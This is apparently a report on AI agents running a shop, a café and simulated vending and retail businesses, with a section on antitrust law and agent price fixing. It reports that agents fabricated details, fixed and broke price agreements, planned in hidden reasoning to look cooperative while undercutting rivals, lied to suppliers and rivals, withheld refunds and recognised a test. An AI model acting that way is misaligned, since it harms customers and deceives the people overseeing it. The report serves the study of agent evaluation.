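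Luna's own statements also need checking. In a phone interview, Luna told NBC News why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, then emailed within minutes to say that the shop sold no tea and that Luna tended to make up plausible details under pressure. In a separate interview with Sherwood News, Luna listed tea first among the shop's goods. The shop may have started selling tea between the two interviews, but a firm that wants to know what its agent has agreed to would do better to check the order confirmations than to ask the agent.

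The agents made job offers and negotiated pay, but Andon Labs is the employer and had to pay the agreed wages. Mona offered one barista more than the candidate had asked for, and agreed when others emailed to ask for a raise before their first day, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese article based largely on a post by Andon Labs.

### What the businesses earned

Neither business has made a profit. The most specific figure for the shop is in The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, which reports that it was "down $62k" after four months. Calculating the shop's loss from this figure requires knowing which costs the $100,000 was meant to cover, and descriptions differ. dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000* describes the sum as a cap on the shop's layout and merchandise, which would exclude rent and wages.

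A rough calculation supports the narrower description. Four months' rent is $30,000, and two full-time employees at $20 an hour (an assumed wage) would cost about $28,000. If the account had paid for both, only $4,000 of the $62,000, plus the shop's sales, would have been left for stock, furniture, the mural and model usage. That seems too little for a shop that Luna furnished and stocked from nothing. The budget therefore probably left out the rent, the wages or both, and the business as a whole lost more than $62,000. The Hustle may also have meant "down *to* $62k", which would put the spending from the account at $38,000, but then the account could hardly have covered both the rent and the wages.

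Part of the spending went to unneeded stock. The Hustle lists misprinted mugs, $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art, and products that Luna reordered even though they weren't selling. A Bloomberg headline from April 2026 already mentioned too many candles.

The café spent its money faster. By May it had taken in a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its $21,000 left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, which carries the AP's figures. Andon Labs attributes the spending to high set-up costs. For those first weeks, that is more believable than Landymore's explanation, needless supplies, because gloves, napkins and canned tomatoes can't plausibly have cost $16,000.

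Sales appear to have fallen after the café's first two weeks, so set-up costs don't explain the later results. The café took 44,000 kronor in those two weeks, or more than 3,100 a day. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that it made fewer than ten sales on most days. Ten sales would match the earlier takings only if they averaged over 310 kronor each, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich. Some early visitors probably came to see the AI and didn't return.

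Tuutti also found that on many days Mona's token costs, the fee for the text the model reads and writes, matched or exceeded the café's revenue. This was mostly because the café sold so little. Ten customers who spend 80 kronor each (again an invented figure) bring in 800 kronor, or about $85, and a human manager would cost more than that per day. The agent's fee is also partly a fixed cost, since Mona has to plan shifts and answer suppliers whether or not anyone buys coffee. With so few sales, the café can't have been paying its own rent and wages by November, so Andon Labs was almost certainly covering them.

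### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first such decision by an AI boss that the company knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. News reports disagree about what Luna did before that. The best guide is the messages reproduced in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*

Luna had written a staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and the shop was always quiet between ten and eleven. The employee clocked in at 11:08. One Sunday, when working alone, they opened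 the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed.

Andon Labs staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, saying dismissal would be premature because there was "no prior formal step on file". It was ready to go further if the staff thought it was giving something too little weight. The staff told Luna they had already held formal conversations with the employee, one of which, according to Huxiu, was a formal warning. Luna reviewed the record again, which also included ignored instructions and $23 of snacks bought on the company card, and recommended dismissal, with a short, respectful conversation in person. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

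The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* report that Luna had given escalating warnings and extra training for months. This account is hard to reconcile with Luna's own message that no formal step was on file. Huxiu reports that employees arrived late a total of 27 times and that Luna never sent a formal warning. The warnings that mattered seem to have come from Andon Labs' staff, who had been managing the employee without Luna's knowledge.

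Legally, the decision was Andon Labs', because it was the employer and only it could end the contract. Who made the decision in practice is less clear. Luna weighed the evidence and could have insisted on a warning. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that it hadn't been sure current models would make this decision at all. But the staff chose when to raise the matter, pointed Luna to the rule and supplied the fact that changed its answer from a warning to a dismissal. The employee would probably have kept the job if the staff had stayed silent. Andon Labs could also have dismissed the employee even if Luna had recommended a second warning.

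Andon Labs later replayed the case on seven leading models and announced that most would have done the same. If the replays included what the staff had told Luna, they show that models agree with a dismissal after someone has argued for it, but not that a model would notice the problem unprompted. A July incident suggests that it might not. An employee warned Luna that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, logged this as "no issue".

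The human sign-off was better than many because the reviewers knew the employee and the history. But they weren't independent, since their own prompts had produced the recommendation they were approving. Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it didn't need to here because the dismissal was warranted. A dismissed worker might prefer a reviewer who had not already warned them and who asked whether a change of shifts would have solved the problem.

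Luna's messages from around the same time show that it believed others had already approved the employee's separation. When the employee left the shop unattended during a shift, Luna told them to come straight back and reported the incident to the Board as further support for a separation "already greenlit".

### Leave, rest days and a new hire

Huxiu reports that the two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received. One came from an employee who wanted to attend a friend's graduation the next day. Nobody else could take the shift, and the employee offered to come in after all, but Luna insisted that the employee take the day off, and the shop stayed closed.

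An employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed after asking a few questions. According to Huxiu, local law forbids working more than seven days in a row, and Andon Labs' staff stopped the plan. Luna's tendency to agree to requests had again led to a wrong decision, though this one would have resulted in too much work rather than too little.

Andon Labs then replayed the request 21 times with different models. In two thirds of the runs the model refused, usually citing the employee's likely exhaustion rather than the law. Refusing was right, but an employee can answer a concern about tiredness by saying that they feel fine, and a helpful model may accept this. Putting the legal limit in the scheduling software would be safer, because the software could reject an unlawful rota whoever proposed it. The alert system would help only if Luna's instructions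 mentioned the rule. In Europe, an employer would also have to consider the European Union's separate rules on AI that manages workers.

Luna could be strict about things it noticed itself. When it saw on the security camera that an employee was using a phone during a quiet period, it tightened the handbook's phone rules. Lukas Petersson told NBC News that this felt dystopian. Luna could easily add rules to the handbook but had trouble remembering them, which is bad for employees because they may be held to a rule that nobody has enforced for months.

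The dismissal left a vacancy, and Luna favoured an applicant who had missed the first interview and whose CV listed more than 15 jobs in a single block of text. When Andon Labs replayed this case 21 times, every run ended with a recommendation to hire. The shop decided against hiring the applicant only after the researchers had discussed it with Luna repeatedly. A second opinion from any of the models tested, including those from other companies, would not have helped here. On the working month, however, a second model would have objected more often than not.

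Luna hired its first two employees and committed the shop to suppliers without anyone asking it to reconsider, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. The prompts mattered most when a good decision required Luna to refuse someone or enforce a rule.

### Safety test or publicity exercise

Andon Labs describes both businesses as research. Lukas Petersson told NBC News that the aim was to learn how to build more ethical systems and to be open about the models' shortcomings. The company never expected the shop to make a profit, according to The Next Web. It has published plenty of embarrassing material, and has admitted that it had to remind Luna to act before the dismissal.

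Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, an article on the local news site SFist, describes Andon Market as a store with no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it, and concedes that writing about the dismissal helps the company. In a post on the shop's website, Luna responds to similar complaints from readers of Hacker News, a technology forum. One reader had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, but the post gives only examples of Luna's decisions, which can't show how often people stepped in.

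Both descriptions can be true. The publicity weakens some of the evidence, though the eggs and the unlawful rota are still real. Andon Labs chooses which conversations to publish, and a surprising failure makes a better story than a week of correct invoices. A sign at the shop tells visitors that it is the first AI-run store, so its sales partly reflect curiosity about AI. An ordinary boutique that handed its purchasing to an agent wouldn't get the press coverage or have a team of researchers reading the agent's messages.

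The researchers are harder to do without. In *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of its startup investor Y Combinator, the company declares that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Yet people stopped the month without a rest day and the doubtful hire, and no automatic system is known to have caught either. The claim makes more sense as a prediction about scale. The profile lists a team of ten, whose work includes watching agents that manage a handful of employees. A chain with 500 such shops could not give each one the same attention, and its managers would see mostly what the agents chose to report.

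## Stock control and purchasing in simulated businesses

Andon Market is a single shop, so it is hard to tell how much of its loss comes from Luna's orders and how much from the rent or the location. In a simulation, researchers can run the same business again with another model, or ten times with the same one, without anyone losing real money on bad orders. They can also replace the agent with a program that follows a fixed rule, to find out whether the agent does better than ordinary stock software.

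### One vending machine for a year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds wholesalers online, orders from them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or offer one deal and deliver another, good suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

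The table shows average balances for agents working alone. They come from the leaderboard, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a later Andon Labs post.

| Model available by | Model | Average final balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
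| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| 24 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| 15 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attributes the $11,182 to a contest between agents, but Andon Labs lists it as a score for Opus 5 running alone.

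The record score has risen quickly, but newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth. Small differences mean little, because each average covers only five or six runs. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than the ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score. The scores also leave out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, and subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

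According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and the companies it dealt with as possibly fake. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. The score may therefore understate how well the model would buy for a real firm, by an unknown amount.

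Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's record balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring it from a person playing the game.

### A simple reorder rule

Shops have long used a formula to decide when to order more of a product:

reorder point = daily sales × delivery time in days + safety stock

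Suppose the gift shop sells 10 mugs a day, the wholesaler takes 7 days to deliver, and the shop wants 20 spare mugs in case sales pick up. The reorder point is 10 × 7 + 20 = 90, so the shop orders when it has 90 mugs left. It sells about 70 while it waits and still has 20 when the delivery arrives. If sales rise to 12 a day, it has 6 left. At 13 a day it runs out on the last day.

The 90 has to include mugs already on their way. Otherwise the shop would order again the next day, when it had 80 left, and every day after that until the first delivery arrived. Mona made a similar mistake at the café when old orders dropped out of its context window.

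The size of the safety stock depends on how the cost of running out compares with the cost of having stock left over. If a missed sale loses $4 of profit and an unsold mug costs $1, the shop should hold enough to meet demand 80% of the time, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%. Economists call this the newsvendor ratio, because a newsvendor decides each morning how many papers to buy without knowing how many will sell.

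### AutoVend: five agents against a rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with a program built on these ideas. Each agent ran 20 vending machines at five types of site, including factories, campuses and offices, for 180 simulated days. It started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. Orders usually took three days to reach a shared warehouse. Each visit to load a machine cost 35 yuan, however many items went in. Goods expired after 30 or 90 days, and the agent was fined 1,000 yuan for each expired item sold.

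The rule-based program estimated demand from the previous 30 days, set stock targets with the newsvendor ratio and restocked the machines weekly. It counted stock in transit, chose products by their past sales and tested small price changes. It used only information that the agents could also see.

| | Final net assets (yuan) | Compared with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 47% more |
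| Rule-based program | 210,970 | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 30% less |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 37% less |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 51% less |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 57% less |

Each of the five agents had three runs, and all 15 runs made money. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule every time, while the other four agents never did. Two of those four are cheaper "Flash" models, and AutoVend did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. The result therefore shows that many agents a firm might choose to save money perform worse than a rule, but it does not show that the best agents do.

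A reorder formula would have avoided several of the errors. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although some of them had stopped selling. It had 2,158 units of one such product in the warehouse and bought 80 more. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to have four items added to a campus machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM made four requests to load more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same requests five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time, often while there were suitable goods in the warehouse.

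These examples come from the logs, and Shi and colleagues don't estimate how common such errors were. But in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly towards the end than in the early weeks, so the agents' decisions don't seem to have improved much with experience. Seasonal changes may explain some of the slowdown.

GPT-6.1 Sol may have won partly because customers in the simulator buy more from a fuller machine, which the agents' instructions mentioned. It kept its machines 89% full on average, against 65% for the rule, which aimed only to cover expected demand. Under the simulator's formula, that difference makes products roughly 17% more attractive. This can't explain the whole lead, and DeepSeek did badly with machines that were 82% full. But the researchers chose the strength of the effect, so a real operator shouldn't count on a 47% gain.

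Unlike at Mona's café, the cost of the model hardly matters here. GPT-6.1 Sol's fees are roughly $240 per run, or under 2,000 yuan, and it beat the rule by about 98,000 yuan.

### A supermarket, online stores and an export business

Three other tests give agents more complicated businesses. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, five possible suppliers for each, a starting budget of 30,000 and a daily rent of 600. In each model's best run, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, out of seven models, kept the store open for all 180 days. GPT-5.5 did best, but its final net worth of 24,351 was almost a fifth less than it started with. A hand-written policy reached 131,510, but the comparison is unfair to the agents because the policy could read data that the simulator hid from them.

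*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving its expert-written strategies only the information the agents could see. The business starts with $80,000 and has 30 simulated days to buy from suppliers and sell to companies in several countries. Fifteen models ran it ten times each, and 51% of the runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the models at $188,488, while the best expert-written strategy earned $436,195. Five other expert-written strategies earned between $127,000 and $260,000, and Gemini beat four of them. The best strategy may fit this market unusually well, because the same team designed both.

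The highest returns are in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), where agents start with ¥100,000 and run up to four online stores for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models, finishing with an average of ¥1,431,425. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

Agents tended to manage too few products. In RetailBench they dealt with at most eight a day on average, and missed between 33% and 88% of the products that were selling best or had run out. The two best models in Business Arena bought only seven or eight products, compared with 26 to 52 for the hand-written strategies. This is probably because a program can check every product each day with very little computation, while an agent has to use tool calls and text for each one.

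Agents also chose suppliers badly. Zhang and colleagues found that they picked the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the highest-quality one only 22% of the time, although poor quality led to returns and bad reviews. In E-Commerce Bench, about a quarter of suppliers are fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding them, so a firm that judged the model only by its profit would miss a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profits were average.

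Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices when they bought the same item again from an honest supplier. One likely reason is that the test deletes the oldest messages once the record gets too long, so an agent has the last price it paid only if it wrote that price in its notes or looks it up.

Breaking legal requirements caused some of the largest losses. Business Arena fines agents that sell without the required permits, and ten violations cost at least $20,000. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a warning and identified the missing certificate, but never applied for it. It was fined $80,000, as much as its starting capital. The hand-written strategies incurred no fines because they checked for permits before selling. A firm can build the same check into its ordering software.

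### Simulated customers and suppliers

AutoVend's demand model uses six months of sales from 99 real machines. Its prediction of total later sales was within 0.7% of the actual figure, but its weekly predictions for individual machines were off by 47% on average. The researchers chose the numbers for how customers respond to prices themselves and did not check them, so AutoVend is better evidence about stocking than about pricing.

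Suppliers are harder to simulate. In Vending-Bench 2, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, and Fan and colleagues criticise these as too random and too easy to manipulate. In their own test, a fixed formula decides every price and concession, and the language model only words the reply. This makes runs easier to compare, but an agent that learns to bargain with a formula may not do as well with a real wholesaler, whose terms can also depend on other customers and recent sales.

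The simulations also leave out many of the problems that Luna and Mona had. Vending-Bench 2 automatically adds deliveries to the stock record, which prevents counting errors, and simulated customers turn up without advertising. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent their own businesses and try to make a profit with real customers. Eight of these ventures had made 11 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Inventing a business is harder than restocking a machine, so this is weak evidence about purchasing, but it is a reason not to treat a simulated balance as a forecast of income.

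### Which purchasing decisions to delegate

Models can earn high balances on Vending-Bench 2 and lose to a rule on AutoVend because the tests reward different work. Andon Labs finds that the best models on its test, Vending-Bench 2, work steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers (some also lied to suppliers). AutoVend has no bargaining and mostly tests whether an agent can make hundreds of small calculations about stock without losing track.

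A firm could therefore let an agent look for suppliers, collect quotes and suggest new products, while ordinary software decides when to reorder products with a steady sales record. A new product has no sales record, so a person or an agent has to guess the size of the first order, which should be small. There is less reason to keep reorders away from an agent that uses a model as good as GPT-6.1 Sol. Before handing reorders to the agent, the firm could run the agent and the existing software on the same past sales data and compare their orders.

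GPT-6.1 Sol chose and stocked products well, but by AutoVend's measure its prices lost about 30 yuan of profit per machine per day, compared with 4 for the rule. Letting the agent choose the products and the rule set the prices or quantities might work better than using either alone, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

Some agents in Business Arena wrote their own pricing programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's program calculated the full cost of delivery to each country and kept a margin of at least 15%. MiniMax M2.5's program charged the same price everywhere, and in one run 98 of its 142 orders sold below cost. A program repeats any mistake in it, so somebody should check it before it runs. This is a manageable job for a human approver, who can read one pricing formula more carefully than 142 separate orders.

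## Price setting by agents and the law on price fixing

Price fixing is an agreement between competitors on the prices they will charge. If a firm's agent makes such an agreement, the resulting price can be illegal even if it covers every cost. In the United States, price fixing is a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for a person, and customers can sue for three times what they overpaid. Claudius, Luna and Mona had no known dealings with a rival shop's agent, so the evidence on whether agents would fix prices comes from simulations, mainly Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena.

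### The Arena and the July 2026 round

The Arena extends the single-agent vending test by putting several agents' machines at one location. The agents may trade and work together, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own balance. According to TechFeed, they can also email each other and send money. They know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. An agent can report a rival to the management, but management never intervened. Every report got the same automatic reply, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

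Three models competed in the July 2026 round. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200. Sol earned 23% less and Opus 37% less than when each ran a machine alone.

Sol proposed the first price agreement. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Sol asked the other agents not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle and argued that everyone would profit. Each bottle cost the agents $1.50. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched Sol's price. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

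To see why Sol did this, suppose 300 people a day want a bottle and split equally between machines with the same price. The prices and the cost come from the exchange, but the number of buyers is invented.

| | Buyers at Sol's machine | Profit per bottle | Sol's daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three charge $2.15 | 100 | $0.65 | $65 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 300 | $0.64 | $192 |
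| All three charge $2.14 | 100 | $0.64 | $64 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, whereas on a real street few people would change machines to save a cent. Sol didn't need every customer, because at $2.14 it makes more than $65 with 102 buyers, two more than its share.

Whether cheating is profitable in the long run depends on how the others respond. If they only match the new price, as Opus did, Sol gains $127 on the first day and then loses $1 a day, so it would take 127 days to lose that gain. If they cut their prices to $1.50, Sol loses $65 a day and is worse off after two days. A cartel is therefore more stable when its members expect fast and severe retaliation, and Opus's mild response gave Sol little reason to keep an agreement next time.

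Opus behaved worse as the year went on. TechFeed reports that it suggested each agent sell different products, but rejected another price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. The distinction was odd, since American courts treat dividing up a market as severely as fixing prices. Opus then offered to end the price war, while planning in its internal reasoning to look cooperative and keep undercutting the others on the most profitable goods. It also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

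Across all the runs, Opus broke 11 price-fixing agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. After breaking one agreement with Kimi, Opus didn't mention it for a week, during which both of Kimi's competitors undercut its prices. The agreements don't seem to have earned anyone much money. Price fixing harms customers while it lasts, but these agreements rarely lasted long.

### Refunds

Customers who received faulty goods could email an agent for a refund. Opus 5 paid them $8.54 across six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. If Sol's $655 covers the same six runs, its refunds cost about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so Opus saved very little by withholding them.

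Earlier models had the same problem. Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested, while GPT-5.5 paid them all. A firm can fix much of this by using ordinary software to pay small refunds automatically, leaving only unusual claims to the agent.

### Cartels in earlier and later models

In a vending machine simulation in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it got them to raise the price of bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself on the result. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so.

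Andon Labs has counted the cartels for some of the models that followed.

| Model | Test | Runs with price collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal business simulations | 4 of 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Internal business simulations | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Arena | 0 of 4 |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The gap between them is only suggestive, because a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. The count for Opus 5 includes games in which it only proposed a cartel, so it overstates the number of working cartels.

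Fable 5 was the more active of the two in the Arena as well. In five runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations and GPT-5.5 never did, although GPT-5.5 had joined cartels in an earlier round. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share about coordination was more than twice as large.

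Both models recognised what they were doing, but this was evidently not enough to make them follow the law. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 4.8 agreed to a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34% after asking itself whether anyone would report it.

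The agents behaved much better in the newest round, which Andon Labs ran in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other, and none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok. All three earned more than the winner in July, so an agent doesn't need a cartel to do well in the Arena. However, Opus 5.5 refused refunds, and Grok refused most of them and lied to its rivals. Four games are too few to rule out occasional collusion.

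### Messages that nobody reads

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each match the other's price every morning. Their prices may stay high for years, but this is usually lawful in the United States because the owners have no agreement. If the owners agree on a price by phone, they commit a crime, even if one undercuts the other an hour later. The offence is the agreement, so Sol's cut to $2.14 would not have been a defence.

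Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but they need more than similar prices. A claimant might show that the competitors met just before a price rise, or that raising the price made no sense for any of them unless the others did the same.

If two human managers had exchanged the Arena's emails about the $2.15 floor, the emails would have been nearly complete proof of an agreement to fix prices. Two firms' agents could send the same emails without anyone at either firm reading them. The US Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds", and a defendant could argue that an exchange between agents does not involve one.

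This argument would probably fail in a civil case, because companies have long been responsible for agreements made by people their directors weren't watching. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a Hilton in Portland, Oregon, threatened to take business away from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association. This was against company policy, and the hotel's manager had told the purchasing agent not to take part, but a federal appeals court still upheld the company's conviction. If a firm is responsible for an employee who disobeys a direct instruction, it should probably also be responsible for an AI agent whose messages it never read.

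There is a difference, which is that Hilton's purchasing agent was a person. A court may decide that an AI agent is only a tool, and that the rules on employees don't apply to it. The firm would then have sent the emails itself, using software, which doesn't sound like a better position. (Whether such a message also binds the firm to a contract is a separate question.)

Prosecutors would have more trouble than customers who sue. A criminal antitrust conviction requires intent, and it isn't clear whose intent would count if nobody at the firm knew about the emails. An executive who had no reason to suspect anything would probably not go to prison. That would change if the executive read the log and let the agreement continue.

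A firm can also face legal action when its agent proposes a cartel and the rival refuses. No agreement exists, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat the invitation itself as an unfair method of competition. It brought such a case in 2010 against the truck-rental company U-Haul, accusing it of inviting its competitor Budget to raise rates. Fable 5's unanswered proposals would carry the same risk.

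### RealPage and shared pricing software

Competitors can also coordinate through a supplier without writing to each other. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the software confidential data on their rents and leases, and that RealPage used the data to recommend rents to all of them. The department later added several large landlords to the case.

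The US Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and did not have to pay a fine. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to redesign features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Under US law, such a settlement needs a judge's approval after a public comment period. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen landlords had agreed by October 2025 to pay over $141 million.

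The RealPage settlement doesn't decide what the law is, and it restricts RealPage but not other sellers of pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same room-pricing software. The claimants didn't argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other or had shared confidential data through the software, and each hotel could ignore the recommended price. For a small firm, the main practical difference between the two cases is the kind of data the software uses. A tool that looks up rivals' public prices carries much less legal risk than one that collects their private figures.

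California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that uses competitors' data to recommend, set or influence a price or another commercial term. It bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and bans coercing another business into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust statute, because a claimant only has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action.

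The definition also covers data that isn't confidential, so two gift shops whose agents run on the same model and check each other's shelf prices might be using a common pricing algorithm. That wouldn't be illegal by itself, since a claimant would still have to show an agreement or coercion. But if the shops' prices rose together, a lawyer could use the shared algorithm as a starting point for a claim.

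### European law

The European Union bans agreements between competitors that restrict competition. It also bans "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged the travel agencies that used it about a 3% limit on online discounts, then built the limit into the software. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless it objected publicly, reported the matter or rebutted the presumption in some other way. The court also held that proof the operator had sent the message did not prove that an agency had read it.

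Ignorance could therefore protect some of the travel agencies, but it would probably help a firm less if its own AI agent had replied "agreed". In *VM Remonts*, also from 2016, the court held that a company is liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the contractor worked under its direction or control, if it knew about the plan, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it. Since the Arena's results are public, a firm that lets its agent email competitors would now find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a cartel.

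### High prices without communication

Pricing software can also learn to keep prices high without sending any messages, which is harder for the law to deal with. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard experiment, which used simple learning programs, much older in design than language models. Each program competed with another in a simulated market and chose one of 15 prices in every round, with only the previous round's prices as input. It kept a table of how profitable each price had been in each situation, usually chose the most profitable one, and sometimes tried another at random.

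The researchers measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

share = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a firm would earn $100 under normal competition and $200 if both firms priced like a single monopolist, a profit of $180 means it gained 80% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing. With two firms, the programs typically gained between 70% and 90%. The share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

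High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level over the next several rounds. The programs had thus learned to retaliate in a way that makes cheating unprofitable, which Opus 5 failed to do against Sol.

They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take more than a thousand years to complete 500,000 rounds, and its costs and customers would change in the meantime. A firm could train the program in a simulation first, but its competitor's program might not behave like the simulated one.

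Language models remove most of this delay. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, read its earlier notes, and chose a new price. Although the agents couldn't contact each other and nobody told them to collude, their prices ended up well above the competitive level.

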